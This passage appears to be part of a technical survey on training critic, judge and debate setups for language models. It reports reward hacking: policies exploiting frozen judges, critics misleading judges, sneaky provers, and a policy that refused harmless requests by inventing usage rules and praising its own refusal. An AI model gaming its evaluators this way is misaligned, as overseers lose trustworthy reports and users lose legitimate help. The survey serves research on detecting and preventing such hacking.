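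The reviser also affects the result, since it decides whether to follow the critique. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train the reviser instead of the critic. They point out that rewarding only the final answer can increase both useful corrections and harmful changes, which may cancel out in overall accuracy. Their reward is +1 for turning a wrong answer right, +0.6 for keeping a right answer, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. Under the same 30 per cent assumption, changing an answer is worthwhile only if the original answer is at least 59 per cent likely to be wrong.

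During training, the reviser received messages that challenged its answer, asked it to check the answer or agreed with it. The messages contained no information about the problem, so the reviser had to rely on its own reasoning rather than their tone. On three sets of science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.15 to 51.49 per cent. The gain also includes the effect of a separately trained module that produced the final answer.

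#### Critics trained for a particular reviser

Essays and research reports can't be checked by running tests, so Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, use a 120-billion-parameter model to score the critic's work. They first show that a critique can look good without being useful. Replacing a small critic with a larger one raised the judge's rating of the critiques, but on average the reviser followed them no more closely and its revisions hardly improved. A larger reviser given the same critiques followed them more closely and improved its text more.

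Kim and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with each of three rewards:

- *Critique quality:* the judge reads the task, the original text and the critique, and rates the critique.
- *Outcome gain:* the judge compares the revision with the original text and never considers the critique.
- *Joint score:* the judge reads everything and asks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect of the text improved. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10.

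They used each critic to produce revisions and trained an 8-billion-parameter writer to prefer the better revisions to its original texts. The table shows the writer's scores on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that it completed without a critic.

| Critic used to train the writer | Writer's score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained writer) | 72.33 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 75.41 |
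| Trained for critique quality | 75.18 |
| Trained for outcome gain | 75.63 |
| Trained for the joint score | 75.96 |
| Trained for the joint score, with critic and writer updated in turn | 76.72 |

The critic trained to write good-looking critiques was slightly less useful than a large model with no training as a critic. The joint score also beat the other two rewards on the study's other measures, but it beat outcome gain by only 0.33 points on WritingBench. Each score averages three sets of texts from the same trained model, so the differences could be partly due to luck in training. In a blind comparison on 50 tasks, people preferred the writer trained with the joint score to the one trained with the large untrained critic by 35 to 7, with 7 ties.

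A further test shows why outcome gain is a noisy reward. The untrained writer's texts improved by 0.97 points when it revised them without a critique, by 2.78 points with a critique from the jointly trained critic, and by only 0.55 points with a critique written for a different text. About a third of the 2.78-point gain therefore required no critique. Comparing several critiques of the same text removes the average effect of trying again, but one revision may still be better than another by chance, and the critic is rewarded for the difference. For a similar reason, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.

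Critics also adapt to the reviser they train with. The 8-billion-parameter writer reached 75.96 with a critic trained for it, 75.08 with one trained for a 4-billion-parameter model and 74.62 with one trained for a 3-billion-parameter model from another family.

A model assigns the joint score, so a critic could still learn to exploit it. Kim and colleagues checked 200 groups of four revisions with a judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, which chose the same best revision in 89.5 per cent of groups. This agreement makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the results, but the two judges could share biases.

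### Confirmation by an outside check

For some tasks, a tool can check any single claim but not all of them. For example, a computer can run the file-opening program on one path, but not on every possible path. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to choose what to check.

In their setup, an answer is fully correct only if it meets every criterion that applies to it. For a biography, each criterion might be that one stated fact is true. Let R be 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it fails. The answer is correct if the product of R over all criteria is 1. Because every R is either 0 or 1, this product equals the smallest R, so the whole answer fails if there is a single failure. Checking the right criterion is then as good as checking them all, and the task of the critic is to find it. This gives the objective

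max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(task, answer, criterion).

The generator is trained to maximize R, and the critic is trained to minimize it. In the file example, the critic might propose the path "/safedir2/notes.txt". If the program opens the file, the check confirms the flaw, and the critic gets a reward of 1 while the generator gets 0. If the program refuses, or the proposed test is invalid, the critic gets no reward, however convincing its description of the flaw.

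The objective is equivalent to checking everything only if the critic always finds a flaw when one exists. Suppose a biography contains ten facts and one is false. A critic that picks one fact at random lets the biography pass 90 per cent of the time, while a critic that finds the false fact half the time lets it pass only 50 per cent. The generator's reward becomes more accurate as the critic improves.

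Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies, checking facts against Wikipedia. The share of facts that were correct first fell from 0.653 to 0.641, while the critic was still pointing out errors that were minor or not real, and eventually reached 0.889. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 and produced slightly more correct facts per biography (25.10 compared with 24.33), but it needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the critic's method. Training against a fixed reward model reached a share of only 0.723.

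The results for code were closer. A 7-billion-parameter model with an average benchmark score of 50.8 improved to 53.2 with the critic's method and to 52.3 with ordinary tests. The critic's method ran 192,000 tests, while ordinary training ran about 7.86 million. Much of this difference came from training on only 2,000 of roughly 22,000 problems, but the critic's method also ran fewer tests per problem, about 96 instead of about 357.

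The outside check is essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones in the biography task, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.607. With a reliable check, the model reached 0.817 with a trained critic and 0.825 with a static one, but it got the higher score by writing fewer facts.

That shortcut is typical of how this reward fails, because the critic is rewarded only for flaws that the check can confirm. A fact-checker can confirm that a date is wrong, but in this setup it cannot confirm that a biography leaves out the most important event in a person's life. A generator can therefore avoid some criticism by saying less. The critic also earns the same reward for finding a wrong middle name as for finding an invented criminal conviction. Wu and colleagues present the method as a way to train models on open-ended tasks, but it still needs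 a reliable test for each criterion, and there may be no such test for taste, values or the quality of a research plan.

### Persuading the judge

In debate, the critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that go against the proposer, so it requires neither a known flaw nor a separate check. The reward is calculated the same way whether or not the proposer's answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the critic earns more by helping the judge see the error. But if the answer is right, every vote against it is a mistake, so the critic's reward is the share of votes that the judge gets wrong.

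Suppose the proposer's answer is right. If the critic admits this, the judge might still reject the answer 5 per cent of the time, while a plausible but false objection might raise this to 30 per cent. The critic's average reward would then be 0.05 for being honest and 0.30 for misleading the judge. The proposer is right more often as it improves. In the debate runs by Kenton and colleagues, its accuracy peaked at about 75 per cent, so for roughly three answers in four the critic could gain only by causing the judge to make mistakes.

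Even when the judge is rarely fooled, critics still have an incentive to mislead it, because training compares critiques with one another. Suppose four critiques of a correct answer earn 0, 0, 0 and 0.125, because one critique won one of eight votes and the others won none. Under GRPO, that critique has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58, so the algorithm strongly reinforces the only critique that misled the judge. If none of them wins a vote, all the advantages are zero, and the critic has no incentive to concede either.

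The reward favours honesty only if false objections tend to lose, as Irving and colleagues hoped. Whether they do depends on how well the judge can check objections and whether the proposer gets a chance to answer them. Trained critics have learned to mislead judges. Kenton and colleagues found that, in early runs without word limits, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length.

When the judge checks objections, this reward is closer to confirmation by an outside tool. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. A true objection has a large advantage over a false one if the judge tests whether "/safedir2" really passes the program's check, but the two may do equally well if the judge only notes that the critic raised a security concern.

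Developers could also use correct answers to train the critic to persuade the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found that the critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy and hard to change. But a developer with correct answers for every training problem could reward the proposer directly. The persuasion reward is attractive mainly because it needs little information and works with any task a judge can read, including those where nobody can plant a realistic flaw or write a test. The other rewards give the critic less room to mislead, but they require information that is hardest to obtain on those tasks.

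| Critic's reward | What it needs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating of critiques of planted flaws | People who can plant realistic flaws and rate critiques | The critic misses flaws unlike the planted ones, or adds invented flaws to catch more real ones |
| Correct verdict on the answer | A check of the original answer | The critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons |
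| Success of the revision | A reviser and a check or judge of the revised answer | The critic gets credit for the reviser's own work, and becomes too cautious or too eager to suggest changes |
| Joint score for critique and revision | A reviser and a judge that can trace the improvement to the critique | The critic may learn to exploit the judge |
| Flaw confirmed by an outside check | A reliable test for each criterion | The critic ignores flaws that the test can't confirm, and the proposer says less to avoid criticism |
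| Votes against the proposer | A judge | The critic misleads the judge, especially when the answer is right |

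## Why the judge is frozen, and what freezing costs

In debate training, every reward comes from the judge, so changing the judge's weights changes what the players learn. Researchers usually freeze the judge to avoid this.

### A reward rule that stays the same

Let θ stand for the players' weights and φ for the judge's. With a frozen judge, training searches for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = average of r(transcript; φ),

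where the average covers the transcripts that players with weights θ produce, and φ never changes. If the judge also learns, the players at step t climb

Jₜ(θ) = average of r(transcript; φₜ),

and φₜ has become φₜ₊₁ by the time they take the next step. The reward is then *non-stationary*: the same transcript earns different rewards at different times, and progress on J₁ may not be progress on J₂.

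Suppose a proposer answers one kind of question with a full derivation half the time and a quick numerical check the other half. At step 1, the judge accepts 75 per cent of the derivations and 25 per cent of the checks. The average reward is 0.50, so derivations have an advantage of +0.25, and the update raises their share to 70 per cent. The reward at step 2 depends on whether and how the judge has changed since step 1.

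| Judge at step 2 | Derivations accepted | Checks accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 75% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Preference reversed | 25% | 75% | 0.40 |
| More lenient | 95% | 65% | 0.86 |

With the frozen judge, the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 measures what the proposer has learned. If the judge's preference has reversed, the reward drops to 0.40 even though the proposer did what step 1 rewarded, and the next update starts to undo the last one. The lenient judge produces the biggest rise, but a proposer that had learned nothing would have scored 0.80 with it, so most of the rise comes from the judge.

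The problem is milder within a single update. GRPO compares responses scored by the same version of the judge, so the advantages in one group are consistent with each other. Old rewards cause problems later through the weights they have already shaped, a running baseline like the one in *SPIRAL*, or stored transcripts that the algorithm reuses. A reversal is a loss only if the judge was right the first time. If it had been wrong about derivations, a developer would want to undo the first update.

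Deep Q-learning, which DeepMind used in the 2010s to train networks to play Atari games, relies on an older version of the same idea. The network Q estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and it learns from targets that include its own estimates:

target = reward + γ × highest Q(next state, action),

where γ discounts later rewards. If the Q on the right were the network in training, each update would also move the target. The algorithm therefore computes targets with an older copy, the *target network*, and refreshes that copy only once in a while. A judge that stays frozen for the whole run takes this further, since nobody refreshes it at all.

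Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they freeze a model judge. They train chemistry models on tasks such as describing a molecule in words, starting from two identical copies of a model. One copy learns to write the description. The other, whose weights are frozen, reads it, and the reward is the probability this copy then assigns to the original molecule. In an appendix, they argue that a shifting reward makes it unclear which outputs deserve credit and can stop the policy from settling. They also describe the frozen judge as a control variable, because any improvement must then come from the policy. They did not test these arguments against a judge that changes alongside the policy, which they leave to future work. In an iterative version, the improved model becomes the judge for the reverse task, but each judge stays fixed until its phase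 of training ends, much like a target network.

A frozen judge is also easier to audit. Before training, a developer can measure how often the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and that rate will still hold for that kind of answer at the thousandth step. If the judge were also being trained, the developer would have to repeat the audit for every version.

Freezing the judge also prevents it from learning the players' errors. Suppose a proposer persuades the judge of a false rule in six votes out of eight, and the judge then trains on its majority verdicts. The false rule becomes a training label, and the judge may accept it in all eight votes next time. To avoid this, a judge that is still being trained would need labels from another source, which are scarce for the tasks debate is meant for.

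Finally, a frozen judge needs less computation and memory. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, list the reward model as frozen in their overview of training pipelines. They note that it needs no backward pass (the computation that determines how to change each weight) and is easy to move to separate machines. Training a model with the common Adam optimiser requires storing a gradient and two running averages alongside every weight. A judge with 8 billion parameters would therefore need 32 billion stored numbers if trained, instead of 8 billion if frozen.

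### The critic still moves the proposer's target

The argument so far concerns whole transcripts. In consultancy the proposer writes everything the judge has to assess, so a frozen judge gives the proposer a stationary reward. In debate it does not, because part of the transcript comes from a critic that is also learning. The expected reward for a given answer is

average of r(answer, critique; φ), over the critiques that the current critic writes.

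Freezing φ fixes the rules of the game, but this average still changes whenever the critic does.

For example, suppose the judge accepts a wrong solution 80 per cent of the time if the critique misses its subtle error and 10 per cent of the time if the critique names it. Early in training the critic names the error in one critique out of five, so the solution earns 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66 on average. Later the critic names it nine times out of ten, and the same solution earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, even though the judge hasn't changed.

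The reward for an answer can change during training even though the judge is frozen, because the critic is still learning. This helps when the transcripts become more informative. But if the critic finds a false objection that the judge tends to believe, the reward for a correct answer falls, and the proposer learns to avoid answers that invite the objection.

So several of the benefits of freezing hold only in part. A developer can attribute a change in the verdicts to the two players together, but not to the proposer alone. A proposer whose win rate stays at 50 per cent may have learned nothing or may have improved as fast as its critic. To tell these cases apart, the developer can save copies of the players during the run and test old and new proposers against the same saved critic. The cycling that Irving and colleagues described, in which agents learn honesty and then forget how to expose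 lies, can also occur with a frozen judge. Freezing the critic too would remove the non-stationarity, but the critic would then no longer put more pressure on the proposer as the proposer improved, as it was meant to.

### How optimisation finds the judge's errors

A frozen judge makes the same mistakes throughout the run, so the policy has the whole run to find them. The judge's error rate on the answers it judges can therefore rise even though its weights don't change. Suppose it accepts 5 per cent of ordinary wrong answers but 90 per cent of wrong answers that use a certain trick. If 1 per cent of the wrong answers use the trick, the judge accepts about 6 per cent of all wrong answers. Each accepted trick earns a reward, so the trick becomes more common. Once half of the wrong answers use it, the judge accepts about 48 per cent of them. The judge would still have looked fairly reliable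 in an audit that sampled ordinary answers before training. Kenton and colleagues saw a frozen judge fail this way when it had no critic's argument to read.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on learned reward models. The paper first appeared in 2022 and its models are long out of date, but later researchers have copied its design. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second, less accurate reward model, the *proxy*, on its labels. They then optimised policies against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

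They plotted both scores against the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy keeps reporting progress. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the stretch in which more proxy reward means less true reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for the gold score is

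R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on how much data trained it.

R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero, and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). For any α and β, the second distance is e (about 2.7) times the first, so the KL divergence, which is d², is about 7.4 times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for instance, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, falls to 1.35 at 64, and reaches zero at about 148.

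*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n reached both the gains and the losses at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar. This gives some support to testing a judge with best-of-n before starting a training run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. A fixed set of preferences seems to have exploitable errors too, so the problem isn't limited to frozen judges.

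### Judges that reason before they score

Unlike those reward models, many modern judges reason in writing before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this protects them. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, and most of the reasoning judges learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then froze each judge and used it to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

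Every policy trained against a judge that scored directly was hacking it by the end of training. The training judge's scores climbed close to the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and later, but they still fell. They kept rising for policies trained against judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training didn't predict this. The table gives it on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

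| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, scores directly using the gold judge's criteria for each task | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons, imitates the gold judge | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, reasons, imitates the gold judge | 89.3 | Very high scores |

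The high scores came from a different kind of hacking. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for several hundred steps, then sharply somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused a harmless request, made up a usage rule that forbade it, marked its response as finished, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge scored the responses as if the invented rule were real, giving high marks for obeying it. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to look for manipulative content, and adding warnings about this exact pattern didn't help.

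The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as its judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent, close behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4, but it scored only 39.1 on the harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 and 86.2 on the two parts. It inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 then tended to mark the other answer down for missing them. The same problem could arise in debates between two proposals, where each side can gain by redefining the task.

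Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress on fuzzy tasks with a stronger, held-out judge, which looks risky if there is only one. The gold judge was much larger than the training judges, and on its scores alone the runs would have looked like a success, but reading the outputs exposed the problem immediately. The gold judge wasn't fully independent, since the training judges had learned from its reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too.

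The experiment had no critic, though. It is easy to object that the user's request breaks no rule and that the quoted rule is invented, and a judge that read this objection might have checked. No one has tested in this setting whether a critic would learn to write it, or whether the judge would believe the critic over the proposer. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute even when frozen. Liu and colleagues gave the judge 32 GPUs, as many as the policy.

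### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

If a judge's errors are fixed, a developer may be able to predict which of them a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried this with judges that compare a mathematics answer with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept responses with no content, such as a single punctuation mark, a bare claim to be correct, or an opening phrase with nothing after it. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of this kind and calculated the *exposure* of each:

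exposure = responses per step × share of responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

A policy can learn a trick only if some of its responses use the trick and the judge sometimes rewards them. Suppose each step has 256 responses. A trick that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5 per cent and works 90 per cent of the time earns about 1.2. The second trick fools the judge more reliably, but the policy should learn the first one sooner.

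Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges in 36 main runs of 300 steps. The policy began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right pattern in 6 of those 12 runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2. For six later runs, they chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of the two simpler measures gave different predictions. They recorded the predictions in advance, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

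A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers was also a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. A fine-tuned judge graded these answers more accurately than the original, at 97.9 per cent compared with 93.3. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one, because fine-tuning had made the judge more willing to accept empty responses. Size doesn't guarantee protection either. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in 2026 accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer on about 85 per cent of the audit problems.

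All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and the advantage formula suggests why. In a group of eight responses where the judge accepts a share q, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20 per cent of responses on hard problems and about 64 per cent on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7 respectively. A successful trick therefore pushes the weights more than twice as hard when the policy can rarely earn the reward without a trick. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But developers want debate mainly for hard tasks, where this effect would be strongest.

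Lyu and colleagues patched the judge with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, but the policy switched to another one, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

The method ranks only patterns someone has already thought of, which is a large limitation. The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 times in about 175,000 responses), so Lyu and colleagues had to introduce them through fine-tuning. The invented usage rules in the experiments by Liu and colleagues emerged after hundreds of steps of exploration, and a list drawn up before training would probably have missed them.

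Debate would complicate the calculation too, because the chance that the judge accepts a trick would depend on whether the critic points it out. An exposure measured before training would therefore become outdated as the critic learned. The developer would also need a second audit to find false objections that the judge tends to believe.

### Keeping the policy away from the errors

The standard defence is a KL penalty. Instead of the reward alone, the policy maximises

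average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the judge is most reliable on the kind of output that the starting policy produces.

The evidence for the penalty is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it could limit how far the policy diverged, but at a given KL divergence it raised the proxy's score without a measurable gain in the gold score. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policy hacked the judge at every one.

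Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got more from the penalty and more still from an alternative. They argue that many exploits are narrow peaks in the reward. A judge that falls for a particular arrangement of brackets gives a high score to a wrong answer with those brackets and a low score to nearly the same answer without them, whereas real quality changes more gradually. *Gradient regularisation* steers training away from steep regions by maximising

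J(θ) − γ × ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where ∇J(θ) is the gradient, ‖∇J(θ)‖ is its length and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply it, the algorithm computes the gradient at the current weights, takes a small step along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how to change the weights to make the gradient shorter. In one setup this raised the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

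The test used grade-school mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the policy's true accuracy as a percentage.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
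| Program's check, no regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 |

Without regularisation, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems while it collected reward for odd formatting. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation brought the policy within about five percentage points of one trained with a program's check. Only the smaller policy's results are averages over several runs. These results may differ from those of Liu and colleagues because the kind of exploit was different. The starting model would be very unlikely to write strings of brackets on a mathematics problem, so a KL penalty strongly discourages them.

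Ackermann and colleagues also tried *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but move its reference point to the current policy at regular intervals. On a summarisation task, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, as measured by a gold reward model. The resets made no difference to one of the other three models tested.

The length of the gradient may also help detect hacking. It rose when hacking began in the unregularised runs, and a developer can track it without knowing the right answers. But the theory covers only exploits that are narrow peaks, and its proofs assume a continuous space of responses, which language lacks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a judge is wrong across a broad, flat region, the method could steer the policy into it and the gradient wouldn't reveal the problem, though they didn't see this happen. A judge whose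 scores favour any confident argument might be wrong in this way, and debate training would push both players toward that kind of error.

A program can block an exploit that can be described exactly. Kong and colleagues found that their policy sometimes copied its input instead of predicting which chemicals would produce a given molecule. The frozen judge rewarded this because the original molecule is easy to recover from a copy. They blocked the copying by checking that the output was a distinct and valid set of chemicals. With the check, 32.3 per cent of predictions were exactly correct, compared with 15.7 per cent without it. Few exploits of a judge are as easy to specify, which is one reason some developers retrain the judge between rounds and accept a reward that changes.

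## Setups that update the judge

A developer can correct a judge's errors without changing the reward at every training step. The most cautious way is to make all repairs before training begins. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the cases collected earlier, and freezes the result while it is in use. But advance testing can miss errors that emerge only during long training, such as when invented usage rules fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge. To correct those errors, a developer has to let a policy optimise against the judge, collect the policy's outputs and retrain the judge on them.

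### Retraining the judge between rounds

Prover-verifier games train both the proposer (called the prover) and the judge (called the verifier), and have no critic. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. Training rewards the judge for answering correctly and the proposer when the judge answers "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The two therefore have the same goal when the correct answer is yes and opposite goals when it is no.

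The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues show that if the judge commits first, before seeing the question, then in every equilibrium it can recognise true claims and no proposer can fool it. If the proposer commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. The proposer's loss on each question is −log p, where p is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". Suppose half the true answers are yes. With uninformative messages, the judge can do no better than p = 0.5, so the proposer's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the judge assign 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, the proposer's average loss rises to 1.20.

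The experiments used small networks and toy tasks. In one, the judge had to determine whether an image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but it could see only part of the image, so the proposer gave it a location to look at. After Anil and colleagues froze the judge and kept training the proposer against it, the judge still accepted true claims and rejected false ones. A judge trained with a proposer that always cooperated accepted every false claim.

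Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. Their proposer works under two prompts. In the *helpful* role it should write correct solutions that convince the judge, and in the *sneaky* role it should write incorrect ones that do. A round has four steps:

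1. Start a small judge from its original weights and train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the untrained proposer and the proposers of earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the judge.
3. Start the proposer from its original weights and train it in both roles against this judge.
4. Add the new solutions to the mixture that will train the next judge.

Only the data carries over from one round to the next. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, so the judge never trains on its own verdicts. Older sneaky solutions stay in the training data, which should help prevent the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared in self-play.

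The proposer's reward compares solutions to the same question in the same role. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of its group, the reward is

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role,
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role,
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

Suppose four helpful solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the second is wrong. The average score is 0.5, so their rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The last two get −1 even if they are correct, because they failed to convince the judge.

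Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for every solution that didn't suit its role, but it worked less well. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the judge could separate them without checking any mathematics. Under the main reward, a very small classifier distinguished the two roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last one.

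To test the judges, Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers solely to fool them. The attackers generally needed more training to succeed against judges from later rounds. After the first round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a judge with a hundredth of the proposer's training compute. A judge with a thousandth of the compute stayed vulnerable for several rounds. Every judge trained on the same number of solutions per problem, so the later judges were not stronger simply because they had more data. Lyu and colleagues tried a hand-written patch, which their policy quickly got around. Kirchner and colleagues' result is more encouraging, although the two setups differ in many ways.

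#### Legibility and the size of the judge

The game was meant to make solutions *legible*, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are right. In the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a proposer only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually largely unintelligible. When they used the game instead, people judged the helpful proposer's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, people did about as well as they had on solutions from the untrained proposer, which solved far fewer problems.

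People also seemed to find sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

The method worked when the judge had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the proposer's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak proposers whose solutions were hard to follow. A judge as large as the proposer did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the proposers trained against it were accurate but also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused these failures. They also suggest that a very small judge may be unable to check the work at all, and that a sneaky proposer can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge like itself. If similarity does make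 a judge easier to fool, systems that use the same model as proposer and judge may be vulnerable.

#### Separating the solution from its explanation

Training for legibility lowered accuracy. The helpful proposer solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while a proposer trained only for correctness solved about 80 per cent. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports these figures and tries to remove the loss by using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. Kim and Lee train a *solver* only for correct answers and freeze it. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's work so that a small judge can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. The translator and the judge restart from their original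 weights each round, and the judge trains on outputs from all rounds so far.

With 7-billion-parameter models, the solver answered 57.0 per cent of test problems correctly and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a reproduction of the original game. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because Kim and Lee changed the original reward and used different models. They also note that their reproduced proposer had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain the reproduction's lower score.

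They did not test legibility on people, and one of their printed examples gives some reason to doubt it. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. The faithful translation from the final round calculates 126 for the second day, then gives the total as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version follows the same steps but gives 126 as the answer, so a reader would need the addition, which the shorter proof has dropped, to see which answer is right.

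### Anchoring the judge to outside labels

Prover-verifier games need the correct answer to every training problem. A proof usually has no final number to compare, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to judge proofs, at first with scores from mathematicians. The judge lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Provided the format is right, its initial reward is

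1 − |judge's score − expert's score|.

A judge rewarded only for its score, like a critic rewarded only for its verdict, earns full reward for a correct 0 even if every fault it lists is made up. Shao and colleagues had experts rate some of the judge's analyses, trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings, and multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. When the correct score is 0, a judge that gives 0 but lists made-up faults now earns 1 × 0 = 0, while one that gives 0.5 and describes real faults earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge's scores were no less accurate. Those ratings came from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise could come from the judge learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

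The proposer trains against this judge and also has to assess its own proof. Its reward is

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-score × quality of its self-assessment.

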